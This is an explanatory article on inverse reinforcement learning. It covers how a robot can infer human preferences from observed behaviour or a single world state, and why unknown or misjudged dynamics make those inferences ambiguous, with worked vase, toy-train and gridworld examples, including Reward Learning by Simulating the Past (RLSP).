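# Inferring human preferences when the dynamics of the world must be learned

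## Background: rewards, actions and the dynamics of the world

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they have done. Its main form in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a system observes behaviour and infers a reward function, a numerical description of what the behaviour was meant to achieve. Behaviour alone is weak evidence of a preference, because the system also has to know what else the person could have done and what would have happened if they had. That requires a model of how the world responds to actions. Most methods assume the model is given. The problem is harder when the system has to learn the model too, often while it is already acting in the same world.

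### A home as a Markov decision process

In one example, a household robot is on its first day in a flat where a person has been living for a while. A vase stands in the middle of the living room, a toy train runs round a track, and a basket holds a few apples. The robot is the learner, the system that has to infer what the person wants and may then act on it.

Researchers usually describe such a setting as a Markov decision process (MDP). A state, s, is a complete description of the flat, including where the person stands, whether the vase is whole, where the train is and how many apples are in the basket. An action, a, is something the person can do in one step, such as moving left, picking up an apple or waiting. The dynamics, P(s'|s,a), give the probability that the next state is s' when the person takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current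 state and action, not on how the flat reached that state.

P includes much of what we would ordinarily call common sense. It describes what the person can bring about, since apples end up in the basket only if someone carries them there. It also describes what happens regardless of the person's actions, such as the train moving on whether the person walks or waits. Some changes are irreversible under P. For example, walking into the vase breaks it, and no action leads back to a state where it is intact.

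A reward function assigns each state a number, higher for states the person likes better. The usual choice is a weighted sum:

r(s) = θ·f(s) = θ_1 f_1(s) + θ_2 f_2(s) + …

The features f(s) are measurable facts about the state, and the weights θ represent how much the person cares about each. For a room with a vase, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use features for the number of broken vases, for standing on a carpet and for being at each door. A large negative weight on broken vases means the person minds breakages, and a weight of zero means they do not care. Omitting a feature from the reward function has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero because, as Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, systems trained on a reward function are indifferent to anything it leaves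 out.

A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the horizon is the number of steps over which the person plans. When the person has acted for T steps before the learner arrives, time runs from −T to 0. The person starts in state s_-T, and the learner finds the observed state s_0. (Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. With a fixed number of steps the model works without one.)

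### How the person chooses

People do not always take the best action open to them, and a model that allowed only perfect choices would give most real behaviour a probability of zero. The usual repair is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the person takes better actions more often:

π_t(a|s,θ) = exp(Q_t(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(Q_t(s,a'))

Here Q_t(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s at time t, counting both the reward now and the rewards the person can expect afterwards. The probability of choosing each action depends only on the differences in value between actions. If one of two actions is better by 3, the person takes it about 95% of the time. If it is better by 1, the person takes it about 73% of the time. If the two are equally good, the person picks at random.

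The values come from the soft Bellman backup, a calculation that runs backwards from the last step:

Q_t(s,a) = θ·f(s) + Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s')

V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a))

Time 0 is the last step, so Q_0(s,a) is just θ·f(s). That determines V_0 for every state, which determines Q at time −1 for every state and action, and so on back to −T. The second line is a "soft" maximum, so when one action is far better than the rest, V is close to that action's value. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) derived the model in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They note that replacing the soft maximum with an ordinary one gives value iteration, the classic method for computing an optimal policy.

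P appears in the first line, in the value of every action that leads to further steps, so changing it can change behaviour a lot. Suppose that reaching the door one step sooner is worth 1 to the person, that a broken vase is worth −4, and that the short way to the door knocks the vase over with probability q. The short way is then worth 1 − 4q more than the long way. If the vase is sturdy and q is 0, the person takes the short way 73% of the time. If it is wobbly and q is one half, they take it 27% of the time. The difference comes entirely from P, since the weights θ are the same in both cases.

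Two fields derived this formula separately. Ziebart and colleagues looked for the policy whose choices are most random, given what the person knows at each step, while still reproducing the feature totals in the observed behaviour. Economists started from a person who always takes the best action but whose reward is partly hidden from the observer. If the hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the person's choices look random to the observer in exactly the Boltzmann proportions. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two derivations give the same choice probabilities and the same backup.

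The same model has two interpretations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) treats the randomness in a person's choices as mistakes, while economists attribute it to reasons the model leaves out. A person who goes the long way round the sofa may have blundered or may have seen a wet patch on the floor, and the formula gives the same probability in both cases. The difference hardly matters for predicting behaviour in the same flat, but it matters for a robot meant to help, which should correct mistakes and respect reasons. Despite this ambiguity, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the model the standard setting for work on which rewards can be identified from behaviour.

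### Turning the model around

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, the reverse of the Boltzmann model, which predicts behaviour from a reward. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for observed behaviour that is optimal; the Boltzmann version relaxes this to behaviour that is roughly good. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents IRL as more generalisable than mimicry, because a reward has a better chance of carrying over to new situations, though copying the person's actions directly would be simpler.

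Let τ be a trajectory, the full record of states and actions from s_-T to s_0. Its probability is a product with one policy term and one dynamics term for each step:

p(τ|θ) = p(s_-T) × Π_t π_t(a_t|s_t,θ) P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t), with t running from −T to −1

The learner looks for the θ that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln p(τ|θ) = ln p(s_-T) + Σ_t ln π_t(a_t|s_t,θ) + Σ_t ln P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

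The last sum does not contain θ, so it is a constant that the search can ignore, as Gleave and Toyer show in their derivation. IRL still needs the dynamics, because π depends on P through the values Q and V.

The fitting procedure uses P repeatedly. The learner starts with a guess at θ and runs the soft Bellman backup with P to get the policy that θ implies. It then simulates that policy with P to find how much of each feature the policy would accumulate on average. If the person's record has more of a feature than the simulation, the learner raises that feature's weight, and if it has less, the learner lowers it. The cycle repeats until the totals match. When there are only a few recordings and the world involves chance, the learner also needs P to correct for luck. Shah and colleagues derive an exact update that includes this correction. The person did not know which next state would follow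 her action, so the update should not treat the outcome as if she had chosen it.

An earlier formula gives each possible trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is correct when every action has one certain outcome. Gleave and Toyer show that simply multiplying by the transition probabilities to cover uncertain outcomes makes the formula describe a risk-seeking agent. In their example, an agent can take a long, safe path to a goal or a shortcut that may end somewhere bad. Under the modified formula, a high enough reward can outweigh any improbability, as though the agent could choose which outcome occurs. The soft backup avoids this by averaging over good and bad outcomes before the person chooses.

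IRL works at very large scale where P is easy to obtain. Rawat and Rust describe an application at Google Maps, the largest published use they know of, that fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A road map already supplies most of what a route planner needs to know about where each turn leads, but a household robot is given no equivalent for a flat.

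### Three kinds of evidence

The recordings so far have included both states and actions, so the learner sees the flat at each moment and what the person did. When both are recorded, the dynamics terms separate cleanly from the policy terms, as above.

A camera in the corner of the room might supply only states. The cup was on the table and is now in the dishwasher; the learner has to work out what the person did in between. Mathematically, it sums over the actions that could have linked each state to the next:

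p(s_-T, …, s_0|θ) = p(s_-T) × Π_t Σ_a π_t(a|s_t,θ) P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a)

P now multiplies π inside a sum, so taking the logarithm no longer separates them. The dynamics have become part of the evidence because they determine which actions could have produced the change and whether it needed an action. For example, someone must have put a cup in the dishwasher, but a petal on the floor may have fallen regardless of what anyone did.

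The thinnest evidence is a single state. The robot comes through the door, sees the flat as it is, and has no recording of any kind. The probability of what it sees is a sum over every past that could have led there:

p(s_0|θ) = Σ p(τ|θ), over all trajectories τ that end in s_0

*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) illustrates the inference with a house of cards. A visitor who finds one in a room will take care not to knock it over, even without being told to. Somebody must have put effort into it, since it "certainly didn't build itself". The quoted words are a claim about the dynamics, P. A visitor who believed that draughts sometimes stack cards into towers would have no grounds to infer that somebody had built it. When only a single state is observed, every earlier step must be inferred from the dynamics and the model of the person.

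### An unknown world and a hidden one

A learner can be ignorant of the world's dynamics or of its current state. In an unknown environment, the learner sees the state but does not know P. A robot may see a vase, for example, without knowing whether a nudge would topple it. In a partly hidden environment, the learner cannot see the full state. A person may know exactly how jugs and water behave but not whether the jug in the cupboard is full. That person acts on beliefs about the state, so an observer has to infer those beliefs along with the reward. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) treats this case, using simulated agents that try to catch fireflies in a virtual-reality task from neuroscience. The two kinds of ignorance can occur together, but they call for different remedies. A robot can learn about P by experimenting with nudges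 and about the state by opening the cupboard.

A learner may know more or less about P. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most IRL algorithms assume a known transition model, their name for P. Some methods need only a "generative model", a simulator that samples the next state for any state and action the learner chooses. A robot in a flat has no such simulator. It can try only the actions available where it is, and it has to reach a place before it can learn anything there.

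Recordings of the person are a poor substitute for trying actions out. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, note that demonstrations show desired behaviour in desired states, which often leaves too little data to estimate P accurately. For example, recordings of a careful person never show a vase falling. Herman and colleagues also distinguish the true P from the P the person believes in, because the person's choices depend on the believed one. Most of the literature assumes that the two agree.

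Another approach is to avoid estimating P explicitly. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, proposed two early algorithms that do this, and Rawat and Rust review several newer ones that work directly from recorded transitions (a state, an action and the next state). These methods still need transitions, which a learner with a single state does not have.

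### Where the question comes from

The problem of inferring preferences in a world still being learned took its present form in a 2019 paper by Shah and colleagues. They observed that a home in which people have been acting is already arranged to suit them, so a robot can infer some of their preferences from the state it finds. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), infers θ from s_0 alone, but it assumes known dynamics and hand-written features, which they call unrealistic. They explain that they assumed known dynamics because, without them, it is hard to tell whether people created some aspect of the state or whether it would have been there anyway.

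Shah and colleagues describe unknown dynamics as a particularly challenging obstacle to realistic use, because "we cannot learn dynamics from a single state observation". The natural estimate of P(s'|s,a) is the share of times that s' followed when someone took action a in state s, and a single snapshot contains no transitions to count.

They suggest, as future work, that the robot learn while acting. As it moves about the flat, it would gather transitions, fit a model to them, use the model to simulate the person's past, and update the inferred preferences as the model improves. The follow-up, as Lindner and Shah described it in 2021, used a robot's random movements to learn models for running time backwards, but still took the forward dynamics from a simulator.

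## Why the same observation can point to different preferences

The reason Shah and colleagues gave for assuming known dynamics is one case of a more general argument, which applies to full recordings as well as to single states. It has four premises:

1. What people do depends on what they want and on how the world responds to their actions.
2. To find out what they want, a learner therefore has to separate the world's contribution from theirs.
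3. Different assumptions about the dynamics make different reward functions fit the same behaviour.
4. Watching people often leaves the dynamics unsettled.

If all four hold, a learner with a wrong model of the world can reach a wrong conclusion about the person, and more observations of the same kind may not correct it. The first three almost always hold, but whether the fourth does depends on what the learner observes.

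### An intact vase

A person has crossed a room five times, and a vase stands in the middle. The learner considers two hypotheses, that the person does not mind breaking the vase and walks over its spot with probability 0.5 on each crossing, or that the person is careful and does so with probability 0.05. The learner did not see the crossings and knows only that the vase is intact.

If the vase is fragile, any step on it breaks it, so the person must have missed it five times. The probability of that is 0.95^5 = 0.774 for the careful person and 0.5^5 = 0.031 for the indifferent one. The intact vase favours "careful" by about 25 to 1, and a learner that began with even odds would now be 96% sure. If the vase is sturdy, say solid bronze, it survives every step and stands there whoever lives in the flat. Both probabilities are then 1, and the observation says nothing about the person. The ratio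 drops from 25 to 1 to 1 to 1 because of a single fact in P, the chance that a step breaks the vase. (A learner that does not know which kind of vase it has found must average over the two cases.)

Three kinds of fact about the dynamics determine how much we can infer from an observation like this. The first is what the person could have done. The ratio of 25 to 1 assumes that the person's route could pass over the vase. If the vase stood in a far corner where neither kind of person would walk, it would survive under both hypotheses and the ratio would be 1 to 1. Shah and colleagues include a room like this among their test cases, as an example of a side effect the person would never have triggered. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues in which assuming the wrong set of options for the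 person was in some cases catastrophic for the inference.

The learner also needs an accurate model of what happens without human action. A toy train may be at the far bend of its track because it runs around the track by itself. If the learner's model assumes that toy trains move only when pushed, it would infer that somebody wanted the train there. Sometimes the state gives no evidence of a preference that people do have. People want the air to contain oxygen, but Shah and colleagues note that it does so in spite of human action, so their algorithm would not infer the preference.

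Events that nobody chose can also weaken evidence. Suppose a cat has an even chance of toppling the fragile vase after each crossing. A broken vase then favours "indifferent" by only 1.02 to 1, compared with about 4 to 1 without the cat, because the vase would almost certainly be broken under either hypothesis. An intact vase still favours "careful" by 25 to 1, since the cat must have left it standing under both hypotheses.

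Finally, the inference depends on whether damage can be undone. Because nobody can repair a broken vase, an intact one is evidence about all five crossings. Each crossing contributes a ratio of 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9 to 1, and five factors of 1.9 multiply to about 25. If a housekeeper replaced every broken vase before the next crossing, an intact vase would be evidence about only the last crossing, and the ratio would be just 1.9 to 1.

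### How reward and dynamics combine

Rawat and Rust write a person's policy as a function of the reward function, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The dynamics don't matter when a choice is a single step with nothing after it, such as choosing an apple from a bowl, because only the immediate reward counts. They also don't matter if every action in a state leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, because the choice then has no effect on the future. Neither exception covers much of life in a home, where the route a person takes today affects whether a vase is still intact tomorrow.

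In the earlier choice between a short and a long way to the door, let the penalty for a broken vase now be an unknown amount w. The short way, which knocks the vase over with probability q, is then worth 1 − wq more than the long way. In the Boltzmann model, this difference equals the logarithm of the odds of taking the short way. If the person takes the short way 27% of the time, the logarithm is about −1, so wq is about 2. The penalty w is then about 4 if q is one half, and about 20 if q is one tenth. If q is 0, no penalty fits, and the learner has to find another reason for the detours. Watching the person make this choice more often would still determine only the product wq, not w and q separately.

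Counting the unknowns shows the same problem. A policy for a world with 10 states and 4 actions has 30 free numbers, three for each state. By Rawat and Rust's count, the reward function, dynamics and discount factor behind it have 431. Many combinations of these produce the same policy, so the learner needs outside information or assumptions to choose among them.

It is possible to avoid the dynamics altogether, at a price. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial estimator that gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of its observed probability:

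r̂(s,a) = ln π(a|s)

This reward fits the observed probabilities exactly, whatever P is. In each state the exponentials of the rewards add up to 1, so the soft value V is ln 1 = 0 everywhere. P only multiplies V, so it has no effect on the probabilities the Boltzmann formula returns.

But the estimator has only restated the person's habits as rewards. It assigns −1.31 to the short way to the door, −0.31 to the long way, and nothing to the vase. If someone replaces the vase with a bronze one, this reward still predicts that the person will take the short way 27% of the time. The person would now take it 73% of the time, because they no longer need to protect the vase. Rawat and Rust explain the error by showing that r̂ equals the true reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, minus the value of the present one. That expected value depends on the old P, so the inferred preference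 includes the old dynamics.

### Every reward that fits

Lindner and colleagues make the dependence on P explicit with the feasible reward set. It contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal, given some dynamics. Here the person always takes a best action, and the reward may depend on the state, the action and the step h. A reward function belongs to the set if and only if it has the form

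r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s') − A_h(s,a) × 1[π_h(a|s) = 0]

for some values V, which may be any numbers, and some penalties A, which may not be negative. The last factor is 1 for actions the person never takes and 0 for the rest.

The formula follows from the Bellman equation, which makes the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. An action that an optimal person takes must be worth V_h(s), the most that any action in that state can be worth. An action the person never takes may be worth less, by some amount A. Subtracting the expected value of the next state leaves the immediate reward. (In their lemma Lindner and colleagues print a plus sign before the sum, but the Bellman equation gives a minus. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also has a minus in the corresponding term.)

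Suppose the person takes the long way round the vase. The present state is worth 10, and the next state is worth 10 if the vase is intact and 2 if it is broken. The long way keeps the vase intact, so its reward is 10 − 10 = 0. If the vase is fragile and the short way would certainly break it, the reward for the short way is 10 − 2 − A, where A ≥ 0 is how much worse the short way is overall. This reward can be anything up to 8, so the person may like the short way a great deal but give it up to protect the vase. If the vase is bronze, both ways lead to the same next state, so the reward for the short way is 10 − 10 − A, which is at most 0.

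The person takes the long way whether the vase is fragile or bronze, and only P differs. A reward of 7 for the short way and 0 for the long way is feasible if the vase is fragile. If the vase is bronze, the same reward is infeasible for any values V, because both routes end in the same state and the person took the one with the lower reward.

The set of feasible rewards is large even for a single P. Setting V and A to zero gives a reward of zero everywhere, which is feasible for any behaviour in any world because all behaviour is equally good for someone who cares about nothing. Under the Boltzmann model, a person without preferences would choose at random, which rules out this explanation for most behaviour.

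### What stays hidden when the dynamics are known

Even with a perfect P and unlimited recordings, the Boltzmann model does not fully determine the reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution of reward across next states, or both. The result holds for the soft-backup model and for a variant that applies the Boltzmann formula to ordinary optimal values.

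Potential shaping assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

R₂(s,a,s') = R₁(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the reward may depend on the next state s'. Suppose γ is 1, the kitchen has a potential of 5 and every other room has a potential of 0. The person gains 5 on entering the kitchen and loses 5 on leaving it. Over any walk through the flat, these gains and losses cancel except for an amount that depends on where the walk started, which the person can no longer change. The potential is zero once the last step is over, so finishing in the kitchen gives no advantage. Every plan's total shifts by the same amount, so the person's choices don't change. An observer therefore cannot distinguish someone who enjoys entering the kitchen and hates leaving it from someone indifferent to both. The idea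 comes from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved, as Skalse and Abate recount, that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

Redistribution across next states does depend on the dynamics. The person's choices reflect the average reward of an action over its possible outcomes, so a learner can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing any prediction, provided the average under P stays the same. Suppose a person sometimes squeezes past a table, and a vase on it falls over 10% of the time. Three different people could be equally reluctant to do it:

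| Person | Reward if the vase falls | Reward if it stays up | Average when it falls 10% of the time | Average when it falls 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hates breakages | −10 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Dislikes squeezing past | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Enjoys a crash | 8 | −2 | −1 | 3 |

All three people behave identically when the table is steady. If the table becomes wobbly and the vase falls half the time, the first person keeps well away from the table and the third seeks it out. Behavior doesn't constrain the reward for an outcome with probability 0, so if the vase never falls, the reward for a fall can be any number.

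Restricting the form of the reward helps in some worlds. A weighted sum of state features, θ·f(s), ignores both the action and the next state, which removes much of the freedom. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition under which behaviour determines such a reward up to an added constant. Consider the quantity

Φ(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) Φ(s')

The reward is determined if and only if constant functions are the only Φ for which this quantity is the same for every action. Whether this holds depends on P, and it fails for the toy train. If Φ depends only on the train's position, it varies round the track, but the quantity is still the same for every action because the train moves on whatever the person does. The learner can add the quantity to the reward without changing any prediction, so watching the person will never reveal where on the track they like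 the train to be. Nor will it reveal how much they value oxygen in the air if they cannot affect it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that rewards are also undetermined in places the person's behaviour never leads, such as a cellar that is always locked.

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the dynamics stay the same. Skalse and Abate show that all the reward functions still possible under the Boltzmann model rank every policy in the same order, so a robot does equally well whichever one it picks. When the dynamics change, the rankings are no longer guaranteed to match, as with the three people at the wobbly table.

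Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. For example, they might set the reward for waiting to zero, then solve for all the other rewards using P. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If the anchor is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Gathering more evidence is safer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reviews recent results showing that watching the same person under two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. Seeing each person at both the steady table and the wobbly one would tell the three apart.

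### Copying the person instead

If a robot has recordings of what a person did in each state, and only has to do the same things in the same environment, it does not need to infer the person's preferences. It can fit a policy to the recordings directly, without a reward, a model of the dynamics or the assumption that the person is rational. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two purposes of IRL, imitating someone and finding out what they want. They point out that for imitation it does not much matter whether the inferred reward matches the person's true intentions, as long as it helps the robot copy them.

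Copying stops working when the same actions have different consequences. Suppose a robot twice as wide as a person follows the exact path the person took safely round the vase. The robot clips the vase because the same movement now leads to a different next state. A robot that knew its own width and knew that the person minded breakages would plan a wider curve, but the copied path contains neither fact.

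Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little. Rawat and Rust point out that a model which only summarises past behaviour therefore had little evidence for predicting the effect of a tax cut. Gillingham and colleagues instead inferred car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then held those preferences fixed and simulated how the same buyers would act under other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

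### What recordings show about the dynamics

Another objection concerns the fourth premise. A recording of states and actions contains transitions, so a learner can estimate P from the same data it uses to infer the reward. This works for common actions but not for the ones people avoid, which often matter most for their preferences.

Suppose the learner now has a full recording of the five crossings. If the person is indifferent, there is a 97% chance that it contains at least one step on the vase. If the person is careful, there is a 77% chance that it contains none, and so no data on what such a step would do. A recording with no such step shows five detours, but not whether the person was protecting the vase or avoiding a creaky floorboard. To decide between these explanations, the learner has to know whether the vase would have broken if stepped on.

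Choices can reveal something about the dynamics even when nobody records the outcome. Someone who always steps over a particular stair has probably learned that it is loose. Herman and colleagues use such evidence to estimate the dynamics and the rewards together, which they argue improves accuracy when data are scarce. The inference is easiest when one of the two is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred from professional tennis players' serves how the players thought serve direction affected their chance of winning a game. The researchers could safely assume a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, whereas a robot in a flat has no such known reward to start from.

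There is also a limit on what choices can reveal in principle. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks what a learner could recover about P if it knew the optimal actions for every possible reward on states and actions. That is far more than anyone could learn from one person with one set of preferences, and it still does not determine P. Two transition models P and P' give the same optimal actions for all these rewards exactly when there is an invertible matrix L, with rows that sum to 1, such that

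P'(·|s,a) = [P(·|s,a) + (1/γ) × (row s of L − I)] L⁻¹

for every state and action. Here P(·|s,a) is the row of next-state probabilities, and I is the identity matrix.

Two small worlds built from this formula, with γ = 0.8, show how this can happen. Each has a kitchen and a study, with two actions in each room:

| Room | Action | Chance of being in the kitchen next, first world | Chance of being in the kitchen next, second world |
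|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Linger | 75% | 75% |
| Kitchen | Head out | 30% | 25% |
| Study | Head for the kitchen | 85% | 100% |
| Study | Linger | 40% | 50% |

In the first world, the choice of action changes the chance of being in the kitchen by 45 percentage points, and in the second by 50. But for any reward, the difference in value between the two rooms is 10% smaller in the second world. Since 0.45 × 1 equals 0.5 × 0.9, the two effects cancel, and the best action is the same in both worlds whatever the person wants. A learner that saw only the best actions could never tell the worlds apart, but one that also saw where the person ended up could, by counting how often someone heading for the kitchen failed to arrive.

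Batra finds that how much the optimal actions reveal about the transition probabilities P also depends on the form of the reward. If rewards can depend on the next state, the optimal actions determine P in every state that offers at least two actions. They reveal the least about P when rewards depend on the state alone, as in the weighted sums of features that Shah and colleagues use.

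## Inferring a reward from a single state when the dynamics are known

RLSP looks for the reward weights under which a person would most probably have left the world in the state the learner observes. Shah and colleagues give it everything else: the dynamics P, the features f, the number of steps T for which the person acted, and either the starting state s_-T or a probability for each possible one. Any remaining uncertainty is about the person. The calculation also shows where P enters, and therefore what a learner without P would have to replace.

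### Adding up the possible pasts

Written out in full, the sum over every past that could have led to s_0 is

p(s_0|θ) = Σ p(s_-T) × Π_t π_t(a_t|s_t,θ) P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

The sum covers every possible s_-T, a_-T, …, s_-1, a_-1, and t runs from −T to −1. A past adds to the sum only if each of its steps is possible under P, and it adds more if someone with weights θ would have been likely to choose its actions.

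Listing every possible past soon becomes impossible. With five actions to choose from at each step, there are about 9.8 million possible action sequences over ten steps from a single starting state, and about 95 trillion over twenty.

### Which way to move the weights

RLSP finds the best θ by gradient ascent. It starts with a guess, works out how ln p(s_0|θ) would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that increases it. Writing τ for a past that ends in s_0, the gradient is

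∇ ln p(s_0|θ) = Σ_τ ∇p(τ|θ) / p(s_0|θ) = Σ_τ [p(τ|θ) / p(s_0|θ)] ∇ ln p(τ|θ)

The second step uses the identity ∇p = p ∇ ln p. The term in square brackets is the probability of the past τ, given the observed state and the current θ. So the learner averages the gradients it would have computed if it had watched each past, weighting each gradient by the probability of that past.

Within a single past, only the policy depends on θ, and the Boltzmann model gives ln π_t(a|s) = Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s). Differentiating the soft Bellman backup shows that the gradient of V_t(s) is F_t(s), the total of each feature that the person can expect to accumulate from state s at time t until time 0. Each step of the past therefore contributes

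g_t(s,a) = f(s) + Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) F_{t+1}(s') − F_t(s)

The first two terms are the expected feature totals once the person has chosen a, and the last is the expected total before the choice. If the action was expected to lead to more apples in the basket than the person's average choice, the weight on apples goes up.

In a one-step example, a vase is intact at time −1, and the person either steps where it stands or walks around it. Stepping there breaks the vase with probability q. The only feature is 1 if the vase is broken and 0 if not. The current guess is θ = 0, so the person picks each action with probability one half. At time 0 the learner sees that the vase is intact.

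If q is 1, the person must have gone round. The expected number of broken vases at time 0 was one half before the choice and zero afterwards, so the gradient is −1/2. The learner should lower the weight on broken vases.

If q is one half, the person either went round (probability 1/2) or stepped on the spot without breaking the vase (probability 1/4). Given that the vase is intact, these probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. The expected number of broken vases before the choice was 1/4. Going round reduced it to 0, a contribution of −1/4, while stepping raised it to 1/2, a contribution of +1/4 even though the vase survived. The weighted average is −1/12. If q is 0, neither action affects the vase, so every contribution is zero and the learner has no reason to change the weight.

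In the first two cases p(s_0|θ) keeps rising as the weight falls, so gradient ascent alone would never stop lowering it. Shah and colleagues add a Gaussian prior, which makes extreme weights improbable. With a standard deviation of 1, the weight in the one-step example settles at about −0.40 for q = 1, −0.08 for q = 1/2 and 0 for q = 0.

### One pass back and one pass forward

To avoid listing the pasts, RLSP uses dynamic programming, which works through time one step at a time and reuses the results. Each update of θ takes five calculations:

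1. Going backwards from time 0, the soft Bellman backup gives Q, V and the policy π.
2. Also going backwards, F_t(s) = f(s) + Σ_a π_t(a|s) Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) F_{t+1}(s'), starting from F_0(s) = f(s).
3. For every state, action and time, the formula above gives g_t(s,a).
4. Going forwards from −T, the probability of being in each state is p_{t+1}(s') = Σ_{s,a} p_t(s) π_t(a|s) P(s'|s,a).
5. Also going forwards, G_{t+1}(s') = Σ_{s,a} P(s'|s,a) π_t(a|s) [p_t(s) g_t(s,a) + G_t(s)], starting from zero.

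G_t(s) is the sum, over all the ways of reaching s by time t, of each way's probability multiplied by its gradient so far. The gradient that RLSP needs is G_0(s_0) divided by p_0(s_0). In a world with 1,000 states and five actions, twenty steps give 100,000 combinations of state, action and time, even if there are trillions of possible pasts.

All five calculations use P. The first two use it to represent what the person could foresee when choosing. The third uses it to average over outcomes the person could not control. The last two use it to determine which pasts could have led to s_0 and how probable each one is. A learner with a full recording can skip those two, because the recording shows what happened.

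Shah and colleagues also describe a version that samples many values of θ in proportion to their probability given s_0, which would show how uncertain each weight is. It was slower and noisier in first trials, and they didn't test it further.

### Five gridworlds

Testing the inferred reward by itself would reveal little. The calculation assumes that the person was steering towards s_0, so the reward it returns will usually rate s_0 very highly, and a robot that starts there will do nothing. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias". The 2019 experiments therefore gave the robot a specified reward that left out something the person cared about, and added the inferred weights to it:

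θ_final = θ_inferred + λ θ_specified

The number λ sets the balance, and the researchers tuned the corresponding setting for every method they compared. They scored each robot by the true reward it obtained.

One rival method penalises deviations, subtracting an amount that grows with the distance between the current features and those of s_0. Another is relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. It penalises actions that leave other states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. Relative reachability needs P, as RLSP does, but no hand-written features. The results below are for a known starting state:

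| Test | Specified reward alone | Penalising deviations | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard version | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
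| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with a vase, the robot's instructions give a reward only for reaching a purple door. The learner finds the vase intact after the person has crossed the room, and infers a negative weight on broken vases. It also infers a small positive weight on standing on carpets, because the person's likely routes happen to cross them. The robot reaches the door without breaking anything.

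The toy train moves round its track by itself and breaks if somebody steps on it. RLSP infers that the person dislikes broken trains, but it puts no weight on the train's position because P already explains where the train is. The robot that penalises deviations from s_0 makes no allowance for this motion. It breaks the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is and so deviates less.

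In the apples example, the specified reward is zero everywhere. The basket was empty at s_-T and holds two apples at s_0. RLSP infers a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative weight on apples left on trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. The last two weights are by-products of how apples get into baskets, but the robot still harvests. The other methods give the robot no reason to harvest, as expected for the two that are penalties designed to limit side effects.

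In the batteries test, the train stops unless somebody puts in a new battery every ten steps, and nobody can restock the batteries. There were two spare batteries at the start, and now there is one and the train is still running. In the easy version, the robot's instructions are to keep the train running and stand at the purple door, while in the hard version they mention only the door. Both penalties treat using a battery as damage. RLSP infers that the person wants the train running and also that they dislike batteries, preferences that Shah and colleagues call nearly indistinguishable here. The mistake is harmless in this gridworld because the robot can do nothing with a battery except put it in the train. If it could also throw batteries away, the same weights could lead it to discard the spares.

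All five worlds are small, and the researchers built each one to display one property. RLSP also had information about the person's starting state that the other methods don't use. The results show that a single state can contain information about these kinds of preferences and that RLSP can extract it, but they provide little evidence about how often a real room would contain it.

### A vase the person never passed

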